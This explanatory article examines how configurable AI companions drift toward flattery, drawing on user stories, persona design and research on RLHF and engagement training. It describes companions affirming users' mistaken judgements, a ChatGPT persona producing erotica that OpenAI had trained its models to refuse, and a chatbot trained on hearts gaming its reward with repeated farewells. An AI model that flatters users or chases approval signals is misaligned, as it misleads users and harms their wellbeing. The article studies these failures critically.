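# Configurable AI companions and the pleaser problem

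## What configurable companions are and why their agreeableness is a concern

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. Some companies sell apps for this, but many people instead tell a general-purpose chatbot what persona to adopt. Either way, the user can choose the companion's name, personality, looks and level of devotion in advance. Its configuration consists of these choices and the developer's, such as what the companion remembers and whether it can send the first message.

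*She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) describes one such companion, Leo. In the summer of 2024, a woman in her twenties who goes by Ayrin online opened the "personalization" settings of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and told it to respond as her boyfriend. It was to be "dominant, possessive and protective", balance sweet and naughty, and end every sentence with emojis. Leo quizzed her on anatomy for her nursing exams, urged her on at the gym, suggested what to eat and responded sympathetically when she complained about her three part-time jobs. It also played out sexual fantasies, though OpenAI had trained its models to refuse erotica. Her husband was many time zones away, and Leo replied at any hour. She was spending more than 20 hours a week on the app, and one week she spent 56.

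Ayrin did not ask Leo to agree with her in any of the four instructions. For a while Leo sometimes disagreed, and she valued that. She said in a later New York Times article, which the Oman Observer ran as *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), that Leo "could check me when I'm wrong". Around January 2025, Leo began to seem ready to "say yes to everything", and she no longer knew how to trust its advice. The Times had found that OpenAI changed ChatGPT at about that time to keep users coming back daily, and that the changes made it overly agreeable. They had the opposite effect on Ayrin, who barely used the app by the end of March. She was spending her time with people she had met through a Reddit forum she had founded for people with AI partners.

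Ayrin may be unusual in that she noticed the flattery, disliked it and had other people to turn to. The pleaser problem is the tendency of a companion tailored to its user's preferences to stop disagreeing and make no demands. The worry is mostly about users who don't notice the flattery, or who notice it and like it.

### Dedicated apps and adapted chatbots

Luka released Replika, a companion app, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Users name a companion, design its avatar and talk with it for months or years. Replika's makers promise a companion that will always be on the user's side, which Tech Policy Press' *For personalized AI, how agreeable is too agreeable* cites as an example of programmed agreeableness. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. Nomi, a later app, gives each user a private companion to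 set up, as Replika does.

Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The platform will continue under a new owner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block a sale because of what the chat logs contain. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

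People began using general chatbots as companions once the chatbots could hold a character through a long conversation. A man from Cleveland whom Hill calls Scott had drawn press attention in 2022 for his relationship with a Replika companion, Sarina. The next year he began using ChatGPT for his job as a software engineer and gave it Sarina's persona, so his coding advice came with kissing emojis. Others never set out to configure a companion. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) interviewed Vera, a 44-year-old woman who had first used AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. Her companion, Teddy, is a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said, "it just kind of happened."

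The developer of a dedicated companion app has already decided that the product is a friend or a partner, and the user adjusts the details. ChatGPT and Claude were built as assistants with their own rules, so a user who wants a partner has to write instructions for that role. Applying the results of an experiment on one kind to the other therefore requires further argument. Some companions fit neither description. Rob, another of Tait's interviewees, runs his companion Lani on a platform he wrote himself, which uses several language models at once.

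### How many people use them

General-purpose chatbots adapted for companionship are more common than purpose-built companions, at least among British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the past year, 33% had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and 5% had used systems designed for companionship. General models may also be growing more companion-like without anyone instructing them to. The same researchers had a language model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulating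 emotion or showing personal interest. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

The most recent figures on young people come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about twice as many had asked it for advice. Almost half of Australian companion users rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was middling. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

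A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, had similar results. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults had a companion, and most of these said they opened up to it more easily than to some friends or family members. But Kirk and colleagues also mention reports as high as 70% for American teenagers. "Companionship" can mean anything from one bored evening to a daily romance, and the totals vary with the wording of the question. The 4% of British adults who turn to AI for companionship every day are probably closer to what most people picture.

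### How a language model plays a persona

A language model is a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text, based on patterns in a vast amount of writing. (Strictly, it predicts fragments of words.) It produces a reply by predicting the next word in the conversation, adding it to the text, and repeating this until the reply is complete.

Software can put other text before the conversation. Developers use this to add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Users' own settings, like Ayrin's four sentences, have a similar effect. If the text begins by describing a possessive boyfriend, the most likely continuation of "I'm going out tonight" becomes what that boyfriend would say rather than what a helpdesk would write. A persona is a character that a model plays because someone has told it or trained it to.

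Ayrin learned how much of Leo consisted of this text when she ran into ChatGPT's limit, which was then about 30,000 words, or roughly a week of her conversations. Each time she reached it, she had to start again with a new Leo that kept the outline of the relationship but lost the details. A blonde character from their role play became a brunette. Leo had also become chaste, and she had to coax it back into sexual conversation. She grieved each ending as if it were a breakup, and by January 2025 she was on version 20.

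A reply depends on the model's training as well as the persona. Developers train these models on people's ratings of their answers, which, as Hill notes, tends to make the models tell people what they want to hear. A user can therefore ask for a dominant boyfriend and still get an agreeable one.

### Sycophancy, validation and friction

When a co-worker showed Ayrin pornography during a night shift, she told Leo about it. Leo replied that it was sorry to hear this and that her comfort came first. This was validation, which means telling someone that their feelings or views make sense, and in this case Ayrin's did.

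Later she read that OpenAI was worried about users growing emotionally reliant on its software, and she told Leo in a message that she felt called out. Leo replied with a wink, "Maybe they're just jealous of what we've got." The joke was in character for a possessive boyfriend, but it also dismissed a doubt she had good reason to take seriously, because she already felt guilty about thinking so much about Leo and having so little attention left for her husband. This comes close to sycophancy, affirming a user's views or actions when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

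The same words can be warranted validation or sycophancy. Whether "You were right to be angry" is sycophantic depends on what happened, and the chatbot has only one side of the story. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires a standard from outside the conversation. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, whose work Stanford (2026) describes, took theirs from a Reddit community where people submit their quarrels for judgement. They picked posts in which the community thought the poster was plainly in the wrong. A model that sides with such a poster is being sycophantic, at least by the community's judgement.

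Friction is the wider term, covering the disagreement, misunderstanding, limits and competing needs that a person has to deal with in a relationship. Ayrin later fell in love with a man from her forum and found this "a little more tricky" than Leo, because she worried that something she said might lower her in his eyes. She had no such judgement to fear from Leo. The blogger Kerns argues in *Selling Sycophancy* that trust is made of such difficulties. People learn how far to rely on a partner from a record of disagreements that ended well, and a companion that never objects leaves no such record. He offers no data, but the argument fits Ayrin, who trusted Leo's advice as long as it sometimes went against her. Friction also includes contempt and jealousy, which nobody recommends adding to software for their own sake.

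### Liking a reply and endorsing it later

After lunch with a friend, Ayrin sat in her car trying to decide whether to go to the gym or go home for an erotic chat with Leo. She asked ChatGPT and made it clear that she hoped for the chat. ChatGPT gave her the answer she wanted, and she drove home.

Her momentary preference is what she picks, rates highly or continues with at the time. It is easy to infer here, since she would presumably have given the reply a thumbs up if she could. Her considered preference is what she would endorse after reflecting and experiencing the results. This is harder to know. One hint is that she had also turned to Leo for motivation at the gym, so on some days she evidently wanted help overcoming her inclination to skip it. Her wellbeing is how her life actually goes, in health, mood and friendships, whatever she thinks of it.

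On a single afternoon, all three may well agree, and the gym can wait. If the same exchange takes place every week, they may differ, and neither her message nor her satisfaction with the reply would reveal it.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how often what people like at the time differs from what they would endorse later. If the two nearly always match, a companion shaped by users' likes is simply a good product, and objecting to it looks like paternalism. If they often differ, a developer who learns from ratings and return visits is learning from the wrong signal, and better technology will only make the companion fit that signal more closely. Kirk and colleagues use a related distinction from psychology, between liking an experience and wanting more of it. But people can also want more of something without endorsing it, as when a smoker who wishes to quit wants another cigarette.

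Even on reflection, people can misjudge what is good for them. They can approve of a companion that is making them lonelier or be ashamed of one that helps. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for having an AI companion could do them more psychological damage than the companion does.

### The pleaser problem as three claims

Critics of agreeable companions tend to make several complaints at once. They are easier to test apart:

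1. The companion stops disagreeing with its user.
2. The companion has no needs that its user must respect.
3. This harms the user.

A companion can lack needs and still disagree. In its first months, Leo sometimes corrected Ayrin but never had an exam or a bad night of its own. *My AI Boyfriend*, an essay in The Yale Review, defines the type as "a boyfriend who always, only texts back, immediately". Personas complicate this because a user can ask for a companion that acts jealous or hurt. Vera's Teddy describes itself as "possessive, protective, devoted". It is not obvious whether a user has to respect a need that one setting creates and another would remove.

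The claim about harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht told Hill that people might get used to endless empathy and come to value their real friendships less. That assumes they have friends within reach. Vera's husband works long hours and her friends live in another country, and she described the alternative to Teddy as "talking to myself or the dogs". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) presents hypotheses about how companions might cause harm, including that a companion which adjusts to its user's tastes may gain more influence over the user's behaviour.

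Researchers have so far mostly studied the claim about disagreement, under the name of sycophancy. Much of that work concerns general chatbots and short conversations. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues had more than 2,400 participants talk with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI about a ready-made dilemma or a conflict from their own lives, and then answer questions about it. This method is good for finding out how flattery affects someone's view of a quarrel, but participants in such a study have not named the chatbot, chosen its face or come home to it for a year and a half, as Rob has to Lani.

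## What users can set and how a setting becomes behaviour

A new user of a companion app picks a face, a relationship and some traits, and perhaps writes a few lines about the companion's past. Most of these choices affect the conversation only after the software turns them into text for the language model.

### The controls

Any Replika user can set their companion as a friend, but only subscribers can make it a romantic partner, sibling or mentor, according to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*. By choosing mentor, a user tells the companion that they are working on some goals and want support and encouragement. Users buy traits separately with coins or gems, and a companion with the "sassy" trait gives sassier replies, as Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work* explains. Users can restyle the avatar's hair, skin and eyes at any time, but only subscribers can pick a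 new avatar after the initial set-up. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that a Replika's mood also varies with what the user writes, how often they write, and how many gifts or coins they give it.

Nomi offers friendship, romance, mentorship or a custom relationship. eSafety lists affectionate, confident, flirty and shy among the key traits, which users can build on but not change once they have created the companion. Users can also write a backstory and "Shared Notes", and choose from hundreds of photorealistic appearances, according to Nomi's store listing. Character.AI's older guide for creators, *Character Book*, describes a quick mode that takes under a minute and an advanced mode for users who want finer control.

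OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four settings that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists. These work alongside a chosen personality, the user's own written instructions and any saved memories. None of the four adjusts how readily ChatGPT disagrees. A user who wants more disagreement has to ask for it in writing, the way Ayrin asked for a possessive boyfriend.

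Memory is partly under the user's control. Replika users can read and delete anything the app has saved about them, their pets and the people in their lives, according to Replika's *Profile Information*. But the Memory tab shows only some of what the system uses. Replika's makers say the system also draws on patterns in the whole conversation history, and they advise users to let memory run automatically and delete things only when necessary.

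Users can also react to single messages. On Replika, a thumbs-up means that the message "made sense and you liked it", while a thumbs-down means that it didn't make sense, the user didn't like it, or something felt off. A thumbs-down therefore doesn't show whether the reply was nonsensical or just unwelcome. On other platforms, users can ask for another reply. CharSnap, a character-chat app, has a refresh button beside each message and arrows for moving between versions. Companies can use these choices as training data, but regenerating a reply also has an immediate effect. If the version the user keeps becomes part of the chat history, the model uses it as context for the next reply. A user who refreshes until the companion stops objecting can therefore remove the objection from that context.

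### From settings to text

Companion companies rarely publish the text they assemble for the model. SillyTavern, a free program for chatting with characters through a language model of the user's choice, publicly documents how it assembles its own. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, every request for a reply includes the character's name, description, personality summary and scenario. The program then adds as much of the chat history as will fit. A creator can also write an opening message, which sets the style, and sample dialogue, which by default drops out as the history grows.

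Other platforms use similar parts. According to *The Basics*, JanitorAI, another character platform, keeps the personality, the scenario, the chat memory and a description of the user in the model's context throughout a chat. On the Chai app, which had about five million user-made characters when Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained* was written, a character consists of a name, a persona and an example conversation.

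All this text has to fit within a limit like the one Ayrin kept reaching with Leo. SillyTavern's documentation uses the example of a model limited to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A character definition of 1,000 tokens takes about half of that. A good reply can run to 200 or 300 tokens, which leaves room for about three exchanges of history. Current models can read far more, but in a long relationship the history still outgrows the space, and the program drops old conversation while keeping the persona. By the thousandth message, the model will still receive "Always on her side" but not the user's earlier admission that she had been unfair to someone, unless the memory system happened to save it.

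Replika's makers advise users to write a backstory in short, positive sentences that use the companion's name, such as "Catrina is friendly", and never in negatives such as "Catrina is not unfriendly", because the system handles negatives poorly. This is awkward for users who want to avoid flattery, since the natural request is "don't flatter me". A user who followed the advice would have to describe the behaviour she wants instead, such as "Catrina points out mistakes".

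### A missed birthday

In an invented example, Dana tells her companion, Tom, that her sister Kate didn't even text her on her birthday and that she is cutting Kate off. Tom has a saved memory that Kate had a baby two months ago.

Suppose that Dana has configured Tom to be devoted:

> Tom is Dana's boyfriend. Tom adores Dana and is always on her side. Tom is affectionate, protective and proud of her. Tom makes Dana feel understood.

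The end of the second sentence nearly repeats a Replika slogan, "Always on your side". A likely reply would be: "She forgot your birthday? After everything you've done for her? You deserve people who show up for you. I'm proud of you for drawing a line, and you'll always have me."

The model is continuing a text about a protective boyfriend who always takes Dana's side, and such a character seldom defends her sister. Tom therefore encourages a break with Kate, although nothing in the configuration mentions her or tells him to do this. Dana said nothing to support "After everything you've done for her", but it is the kind of thing he would say. "I'm proud of you" comes almost directly from the persona, and "you'll always have me" makes losing Kate seem less serious. The baby is mentioned in the text the model reads, but the reply leaves it out because it doesn't help Dana's case.

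*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings. In his reply, Tom accepts as fact that Kate forgot, though she may have sent a card that hasn't arrived. He also accepts Dana's judgement that one missed birthday is enough to end the relationship. Sympathy for Dana's hurt would not be sycophantic, because anyone might feel hurt in her position.

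Now suppose that Dana has written a caring but frank Tom:

> Tom is Dana's affectionate and patient boyfriend. He cares how her life goes over the years as well as how she feels tonight. When she plans something that is hard to undo, he asks about what he doesn't know and tells her plainly if he thinks it is a mistake. He leaves the decision to her.

This Tom might answer: "I'm sorry. That hurts, especially from your sister. Has she done this before, or is it the first time, with the baby? If it's the first time, I think cutting her off would be a mistake. You could tell her that it hurt and see what she says." The sympathy comes from "affectionate". The fourth sentence applies because cutting off a sister is hard to undo. That sentence tells Tom to ask about what he doesn't know, which makes the baby relevant.

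Dana might explain that Kate has belittled her for twenty years and that the birthday was the last straw. The frank Tom now has reason to change his view and could help her plan how to distance herself from Kate. The devoted Tom would have said much the same either way, so Dana can't tell from his support whether she is right.

The frank configuration has drawbacks. Tom hears only Dana's side and may be wrong about Kate, and on a bad night Dana may want comfort without questions. She can also remove his frankness whenever she likes by refreshing the reply or deleting a sentence from the persona.

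### What people ask for

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people in the United States and Britain why and how they had customised an AI. Most had customised a general chatbot, with 63% using ChatGPT or another OpenAI service and only 5% using Character.AI. The most common motive was to get more useful help with less effort (83%), but 40% wanted emotional support or companionship, and 19% wanted more pushback.

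Participants who wanted companionship tended to ask for empathy, patience, calm, reassurance and a non-judgemental tone. One hoped for "a digital friend". Another wanted to discuss something stressful without repeating the background each time. Those who wanted pushback asked for bluntness, honest feedback and correction when they were wrong. One asked for an AI that would be harsh about unfinished tasks but also listen and give advice, and explained, "I didn't want it to always be telling me it's okay." Most participants gave several motives, so the same person can easily want both warmth and honesty.

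Asking for honesty did not always produce it. One participant found recent models "awfully sycophantic" and tried to change this, but the AI was "quite resistant to my instructions". About 70% of participants changed their settings again after the first attempt, and 41% had involved the AI in its own customisation. Some did so because they thought a friend should have a say ("This is a relationship, not a dictator ship," one wrote). Others asked the AI to improve their instructions, which means an agreeable model can help write the instructions meant to make it less agreeable.

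Several participants said they trusted the AI more after setting its tone, sources or limits themselves. Skjuve and colleagues warn that this trust may be misplaced, because they had no evidence that the customised systems were more accurate. They call the feeling of shaping an AI "pseudo-autonomy" when the provider still controls its important behaviour. Their participants were paid volunteers who already customised AI, and they described their motives from memory. The 19% is therefore a poor guide to how many companion users in general want disagreement, but it shows that some people do.

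### Why warmth changes more than tone

OpenAI presents ChatGPT's characteristics as changing the feel of the replies while keeping "the same capabilities". This is probably true for some settings, such as emojis, but there is reason to doubt it for warmth.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language, without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen. All five date from 2024 and are well behind the models of late 2026.

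Before and after this training, the models answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across models and tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on the medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the three researchers work, gives the example of asking a model whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

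The gap between the warm models and the originals grew when the researchers made the questions more conversational. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap was 11.9 points, even without a false belief. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, which is a little surprising because users may express a lot of closeness to a companion. When users showed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

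Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. It seems that the models could still answer correctly but did so less often when they sounded kind.

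One possible explanation is that the models learned from human writing in which warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together, because people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. A model trained to use warmer language may therefore become more accommodating too. Another possible explanation is that people who rated the models' earlier replies had rewarded warmth over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the question open.

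A developer who builds a companion by retraining a model on affectionate dialogue is doing something close to this experiment, while a user who moves a slider or writes "be warm" is making a milder change. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to ask three of the models for warmth, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Still, when users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points for the Qwen model and up to 12 for the larger Llama.

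These results are harder to apply to Dana, because there is no agreed right answer about whether to forgive a sister. Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal-advice scenarios. They think their experiment may understate the problem for companions, since they trained on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones. But commercial developers may have better training methods, and messages that combine sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice. So the "affectionate" setting could make the frank Tom less frank than Dana intended, though nobody has measured how much this happens in a current companion.

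### When a limit holds

A configuration can also determine when the companion may write first. Replika promises in its store listing that the companion will check in "when it matters" and nudge users to do things like message a friend again. That could be good for Dana and Kate. But if Dana tells Tom to stop bringing up her sister, or to leave her alone for the evening, it matters whether anything in the system makes him comply.

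Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined this in twelve open-source projects. Four were companion systems, four were assistants built on similar mechanisms, one was a system meant for both purposes, and three were components, such as a memory store, that plug into other software. The researchers read the code and prompts but did not run the programs, so their findings concern what each system's design allows.

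Some limits on when a system contacts the user are in the code, and others are only in the prompt. Miru, a companion, has code that checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers an unprompted message. N.E.K.O, another companion, pauses contact after the user says goodbye. The assistant Sentient holds back notifications during quiet hours. In these three systems, the model may propose a message, but the program can block it. In GAIA, another assistant, the prompt tells the model to stop without notifying the user if a background task starts by mistake, but no code enforces this. dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that wakes a companion after a period of silence, sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model writes a special marker to stay quiet.

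A user's "no" also had different results in different systems:

| System | What happens after the user declines |
|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to play a game comes later |
| Leon (assistant) | A model judges whether the reply was a refusal; if so, similar suggestions become rarer |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer |
| Miru (companion) | The response goes into a record of the relationship |

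Leon's rule lasts, but the model could misread "maybe later" in either direction. In Miru, the refusal may keep affecting how the companion treats the user, and Feng and colleagues found no code that would show her the record. Users can't tell from the conversation whether a companion that has stopped asking is obeying a rule, following an instruction for the moment, or waiting for a timer to run out.

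Memory differed in a similar way. GAIA is prompted to treat only the user's own statements as evidence about her, so that the assistant's guesses are not treated as facts. Miru also stores the model's own impressions, which the user may never have confirmed. After the birthday conversation, a system like GAIA might record that Dana was angry with Kate. A system like Miru might record that Dana's family doesn't value her, and the model would read this before later replies. Ombre-Brain, a memory component for companions, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A system using such a formula could remember the furious evening for longer than the dull phone call in which the sisters made up.

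The companions were more likely than the assistants to store the model's own interpretations of the user and to treat the relationship itself as a reason to message them. Miru's prompt, for example, describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. But the division was not strict, since N.E.K.O records users' corrections and Sentient, an assistant, also keeps facts about health and relationships. Commercial companions may differ from all twelve systems, but outsiders cannot inspect their code to check.

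Feng and colleagues recommend storing refusals as rules that the software enforces. This works well for rules about contact, because a program can check a clock or count messages. Frankness is harder to enforce, because no simple check can tell whether Tom's reply about Kate was honest or merely agreeable. A developer could have a second model judge the reply, but that model would also be following a prompt. Dana's request for a frank companion therefore remains an instruction, and how far Tom follows it depends largely on what the model's training has rewarded.

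## How training on approval and engagement rewards agreement

To build a chatbot, companies start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then train it on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

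People can't rate every reply, so developers ask them to compare a sample, usually two at a time. The developers then train a reward model to predict which reply people would choose, and this model can score far more replies than anyone could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. How readily Tom disagrees with Dana depends on which replies those people chose and how strongly the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores.

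### From comparisons to scores

Suppose that raters read Dana's message about her sister and choose between a devoted reply and a frank one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into one score for each reply. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, in which the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

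Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the two scores are equal, d is zero and each reply wins half the time. A developer who knows how often A wins can calculate the gap as d = ln(P / (1 − P)). If agreeing replies win 60% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A 60 to 40 lead is modest and has innocent explanations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that raters may choose a reply because it feels more supportive or saves the user's face, even if they don't share the user's belief. It cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake and reward the reply that repeats it.

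Based on that last possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. They have not tested this, but it matters for companions. A paid rater has no stake in Dana's quarrel with Kate, but when Dana gives Tom's reply a thumbs-up, she is judging a reply about her own conduct.

Raters' working conditions may also affect training. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress may change which replies raters prefer, and that averaging across raters would not remove the change if many of them shifted in the same direction. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

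### How a small lead grows

A developer who pushed only for high scores could end up with strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore usually weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. For this trade-off, the ideal result has an exact formula:

> new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

The tilt strength, β, sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two replies. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × gap), which is 1.5 to the power β when the gap is ln(0.6/0.4).

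| Tilt strength | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

At a tilt strength of 1 and an even start, the chatbot agrees exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. At 10, it almost always agrees, although raters chose the disagreeing reply two times in five. The training maximises the score, so a mild preference can become a near-universal habit. (A tilt strength means something only relative to the scale of the scores.)

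The table assumes that all agreeing replies have one score and all disagreeing replies another. In practice, scores vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues give the general condition. They consider messages in which the user is mistaken, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Agreement grows if, and only if, the average of exp(β × score) is higher among the agreeing replies. The size of the change is

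> p × (1 − p) × (average for agreeing replies − average for correcting replies) / Z

where p is the original share of agreeing replies. In the example with a tilt strength of 5, the averages are 7.6 and 1 if we set the lower score to zero, and Z is 4.3. The change is 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or about 38 percentage points, which takes agreement from 50% to 88%. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost never agrees with the mistake. A model that is sure of a fact before this stage is therefore fairly safe from a moderate push, while one that wavers is not.

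When the push is very light, agreement increases only if agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones. A few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins in that average. For example, if nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons, but the tenth encourages something dangerous and wins only 1%, agreeing replies score slightly lower on average, and a very light push reduces agreement. At a tilt strength of 5, however, the dangerous reply almost disappears, the other agreeing replies become more common, and agreement rises from 50% to 87%. The chatbot can therefore end up flattering users even when raters firmly reject the worst kind of agreement.

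A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies, and the software sends the one that the reward model scores highest. If half of the chatbot's replies agree with the user and the reward model always ranks agreement first, the user sees a disagreeing reply only when all the candidates disagree. With four candidates, this happens one time in sixteen, so the user sees agreement about 94% of the time. Real reward models are less consistent, so the effect would be smaller.

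Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took quiz questions with known answers and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions, as the theory predicts, and less common on the rest.

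This kind of training can also make a chatbot more truthful where the reward model scores good corrections highly. Good corrections are easier to identify for a quiz question than for a family quarrel, where raters can't look up the answer and may give more weight to a supportive tone. Shapira and colleagues did not test cases like the quarrel. Their formula also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, though they use it to derive a penalty on agreement that developers could subtract from the reward score.

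### When users' behaviour supplies the ratings

Paid comparisons are slow and expensive, but a companion company can also collect data from its users. Chai, the character-chat app, was an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's researchers turned ordinary use into labels. In one version, they counted a reply as engaging if the user then sent more messages, and in another they counted it as a failure if the user regenerated it. The company also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, so they provided little information.

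The chatbot was a model with 6 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, which the researchers had trained on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. It wrote four candidate replies, and a reward model picked one. Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model, conversations became up to 70% longer. A separate thirty-day test compared the kinds of label:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
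|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding the kinds of replies that users regenerated barely lengthened conversations, but it increased retention twice as much as favoring replies predicted to keep users talking. Companies call both conversation length and retention "engagement", though the two are evidently different.

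The regeneration label could teach such a system to agree without anyone intending it. If Dana refreshes Tom's reply because he questioned her plan, his reply goes into the data as a failure. After learning from many such cases, the system will pick fewer replies that question other users too. But users also refresh garbled replies, and a small model in 2023 presumably produced plenty of those, so Chai's gains may come more from coherence than from flattery.

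Meta later trained on a direct sign of approval, the heart emoji that users can add to replies from Meta AI, its general chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots on at least a million real prompts each. Giving the heart signal a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The larger increase is still small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. The biggest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, although Meta AI was not designed specifically as a companion.

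The replies became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and ended with about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user was having a bad day. The original reply asked what was on their mind, while the version that scored higher on predicted hearts dropped that question, assured them that "tough times are temporary" and offered a list of resources. The chatbot with the heaviest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to give farewells high scores.

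Helpfulness scores also fell, by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. The heart model distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues therefore kept the separate safety reward and preferred the lighter weight.

Chai and Meta both used labels as a stand-in for satisfaction, but Chai's favoured replies that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured those that ended the conversation. A chatbot trained on such a signal learns whatever behaviour correlates with it, which may or may not include agreement.

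### Engagement and obedience together

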